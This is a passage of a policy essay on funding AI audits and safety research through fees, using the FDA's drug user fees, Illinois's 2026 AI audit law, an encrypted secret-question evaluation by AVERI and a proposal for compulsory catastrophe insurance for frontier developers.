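Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge for reviewing new drugs in 1992, in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) starts from an amount in the statute, $1.434bn, and adds inflation and the cost of agreed improvements to reach a target of $1.556bn. A fifth comes from application fees and the rest from yearly fees on approved products:

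20% × $1.556bn ÷ 66.5 expected applications ≈ $4.68m per application

80% × $1.556bn ÷ about 2,815 products ≈ $442,000 per product

The expected number of applications is a ten-year average. The fee is half as much for applications that don't need clinical data. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* explains that a small business can ask the agency to waive the fee for its first application. Other companies pay when they apply. They get 75 percent back if the FDA refuses to accept the application for review, but no refund if it reviews the drug and rejects it.

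The median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the law, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians.

Researchers disagree about how much of this the fees caused. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two main positions. In a 2003 study, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that every 100 additional staff shortened approval times by 3.3 months. They concluded that the extra staff mattered, whatever the source of the money, and that approvals had begun to speed up before the fees started. In a 2004 study, Mary Olson allowed for staffing and workload and still found that the fees had cut average review times by 34 percent. She thought the fees had made the agency more sensitive to delay.

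This disagreement matters for whether a special fee on AI developers is worthwhile. If Carpenter is right, a government could get the same capacity by giving a public evaluation institute more tax money, but if Olson is right, the conditions attached to the money also change how an agency behaves. A fee that came with deadlines, for example, might lead evaluators to finish before a model's release, but it might also lead them to stop testing too early.

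### Whether the fees bend the regulator

Neither system gives the regulator an obvious financial reason to go easy on one company. A reactor owner pays the same yearly fee whatever the inspectors find, and a troubled plant that needs more inspections pays more in service charges. An approved drug adds a yearly product fee, but the revenue target is already fixed, so an extra product mainly lowers the fee on the others.

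Payers have a better chance of influencing the terms of the whole system, especially at the FDA, whose authority to collect drug fees lasts only five years at a time. The current authority will lapse in September 2027 unless Congress renews it (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with the drug industry over how it will use the money and what targets it will meet. Orelli (2026) reports in *BIO 2026* that the latest round took 127 sessions. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group and one of the lead negotiators, supports the result and has urged Congress to renew the fees on time (BIO, 2026).

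These talks take place in private. Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*, examined the separate meetings the FDA holds for patients, consumers and other outsiders. In the most recent round they studied, 45 of the 54 attendees they examined had ties to the drug industry. They also report that industry fees of all kinds made up over 70 percent of the FDA's budget for human drugs in 2025. Even if no single company can threaten an agency that relies so heavily on fees, the agency still needs an agreement the industry will support.

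It is much harder to show that the fees have led to worse decisions. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites earlier research arguing that repeated renegotiation had increased the industry's influence and lowered scientific standards. Olson raised the possibility that the fees made reviewers more willing to risk approving a bad drug to avoid delaying a good one. But she also found that the FDA became less responsive to differences between companies after the fees began, and Carpenter's team found no evidence that larger or more politically active companies gained more from them.

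Forrest and colleagues found only 15 studies of what influences FDA approvals besides clinical evidence, and more than half came from Carpenter's and Olson's research programmes. Ten of the 15 used speed as a main outcome. Speed is a poor measure of influence, because a review can be faster when the agency has more staff or when it asks fewer questions. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against the advice of its committee, and a congressional inquiry later criticised how closely the agency had worked with the manufacturer. The case doesn't show whether the agency would have acted differently if taxes had funded it.

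The safest lesson for an AI fee is probably to keep payers out of negotiations over the regulator's work. The NRC recalculates its fees every year and takes public comments, which reactor owners can submit like anyone else. An AI regulator would have far fewer payers than either agency, so each would have more to gain from lobbying. In the $50m example, A alone would save $2m a year from a 10 percent budget cut.

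### Illinois makes each developer buy an audit

Illinois has instead become the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying with its AI safety law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315, in July 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that "large" means annual revenue above $500m, counting affiliated companies, and that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

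Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the law as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in Illinois, wherever the developer is based. That would include effectively every major developer in the world. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and up to $3m for later ones, which only the state's attorney general can enforce. These penalties are small for companies of this size. If a thorough audit cost $10m, paying the fine could be cheaper, although few companies would want their customers to know they had made that choice.

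The duty stops developers from opting out of audits, but it does much less for shared work. Suppose the five developers each spend $10m on their audits, and each auditor uses $3m of that to develop methods that would work equally well on any model. Together they would spend $15m on methods, although one common set would cost $3m. But a developer that paid for the common set would help its rivals' auditors as much as its own, so each developer still has an incentive to free ride.

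An auditor with several clients could spread the cost of a good method across them, but it would then have a commercial reason to keep the method from other auditors. The audit duty could therefore fund some club goods, but it would fund open goods only by accident.

Auditors will need shared methods like the one used in a recent experiment with secret test questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes how the non-profit AVERI tested one of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on unused prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate suite. The model and the prompts went into a secure computing environment in encrypted form, so Google couldn't read the questions and AVERI couldn't copy the model. Encryption added less than 5 percent to the computing work. Most of the expense came from negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, and later audits might be able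 to reuse some of that work.

AVERI took no payment for the test and refuses cash from leading AI companies. Its head, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has suggested that the industry could finance auditing from a common pool, with a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". If contributions were compulsory and the pool funded audit methods as well as audits, it would be close to an earmarked levy.

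AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill. Its critics included the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, the group argued that no credible system of independent AI audits exists yet, and that even 18 months would be a tight schedule for implementing the law. That objection is also a good argument for funding shared methods before 2028, and the association's members could help fund them. Tech Jack Solutions lists unspecified fees among the requirements of the bill that passed the state Senate. Even if the final law includes fees, they wouldn't pay for common test suites if they only cover the state's administrative costs.

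### Insurance as a way to fund research

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Cristian Trout, December 2025) argues that compulsory insurance could get developers to pay for shared research without a government running the fund. An insurer pays when its customers cause harm, so it can gain by spending money to prevent accidents, but only if it insures enough of the companies that benefit.

Suppose $50m of research would lower each developer's expected insurance claims by $20m. If five insurers each covered one developer, none of them would spend $50m to save $20m. A single insurer covering all five would save $100m, so it could profit from funding research that no developer would fund alone. Compulsory insurance would also stop developers from cancelling their policies once the research has made accidents less likely.

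Trout thinks such an insurer is unlikely to appear on its own, and that a careless law wouldn't create one. If every AI business had to carry modest cover for all kinds of harm, ordinary insurers would compete to sell it, exclude catastrophes where they could, and do little research. He proposes a much narrower law with these conditions:

- It would apply only to the few developers of the most advanced models, and only to named catastrophic risks.
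- Each developer would need a lot of cover, perhaps $2bn or more, and insurers could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or biological and chemical weapons.
- Developers could not use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.
- Insurers would need a high rating for financial strength.

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at 6 to 10 percent of the insured amount each year. He thinks the market would probably fail much above $500m. The developers could then form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they couldn't agree on one, the government could make insurance companies set up a joint association to cover them, though it would probably charge more and do less research than a mutual.

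If the same prices applied to $2bn of cover, each developer would pay $120m to $200m a year, and the five together would pay up to $1bn. A twentieth of that $1bn would fund $50m of research.

American nuclear power offers a partial precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reactor owners realised that one company's mistake could ruin the whole industry's reputation. They created a body that inspects plants, conducts research and collects good practices, and later set up a mutual insurer. Owners must join the inspection body to buy the mutual's insurance, and the inspections affect the price. Trout regards this as an unusually successful case of self-regulation, although it also depends on a federal regulator that can revoke licences. Another specialist insurer was already covering the operators' liability when the accident happened, so having an insurer was evidently not enough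 to prevent it.

The scheme's success for AI would depend on liability law. When companies are liable only for carelessness, courts tend to judge them against normal practice in their industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry might then prefer to keep that standard low, because research that raised it would make the insurer's customers easier to sue. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

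Even then, the insurer would fund only some kinds of research. It could gain from better tests for dangerous capabilities or better ways to control AI agents, but Trout accepts that the insurer would have little reason to pay for entirely new ways of building AI that don't affect its customers' current products. That leaves out much of the exploratory work that developers are also least likely to fund.

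Pricing would also be difficult, since no one has records of past AI catastrophes. Trout replies that insurers could set rough prices by the scale of a company's operations and refuse to cover companies that lack basic protections. But five customers are very few to spread a risk across. If they paid $1bn a year between them, one $2bn claim would use up two years' premiums, and a flaw common to several models could produce several claims at once. The insurer would need large reserves or outside backing before it could safely spend much on research.

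A mutual would also put developers back in control of the money, because they would own the insurer. They could steer its research away from questions whose answers might delay their products. Trout expects shared ownership to help, because developers would pay for each other's accidents and so would want to monitor each other. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, although it did not fund his research.

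He is more critical of flat levies that pay for accidents, such as the American tax on each barrel of oil that finances a fund for cleaning up spills. Companies pay the same rate however careful they are, so the fund gives them no reason to prevent spills. A levy on AI revenue that paid for research would not cover the accidents developers cause, but it would not reward careful developers either.
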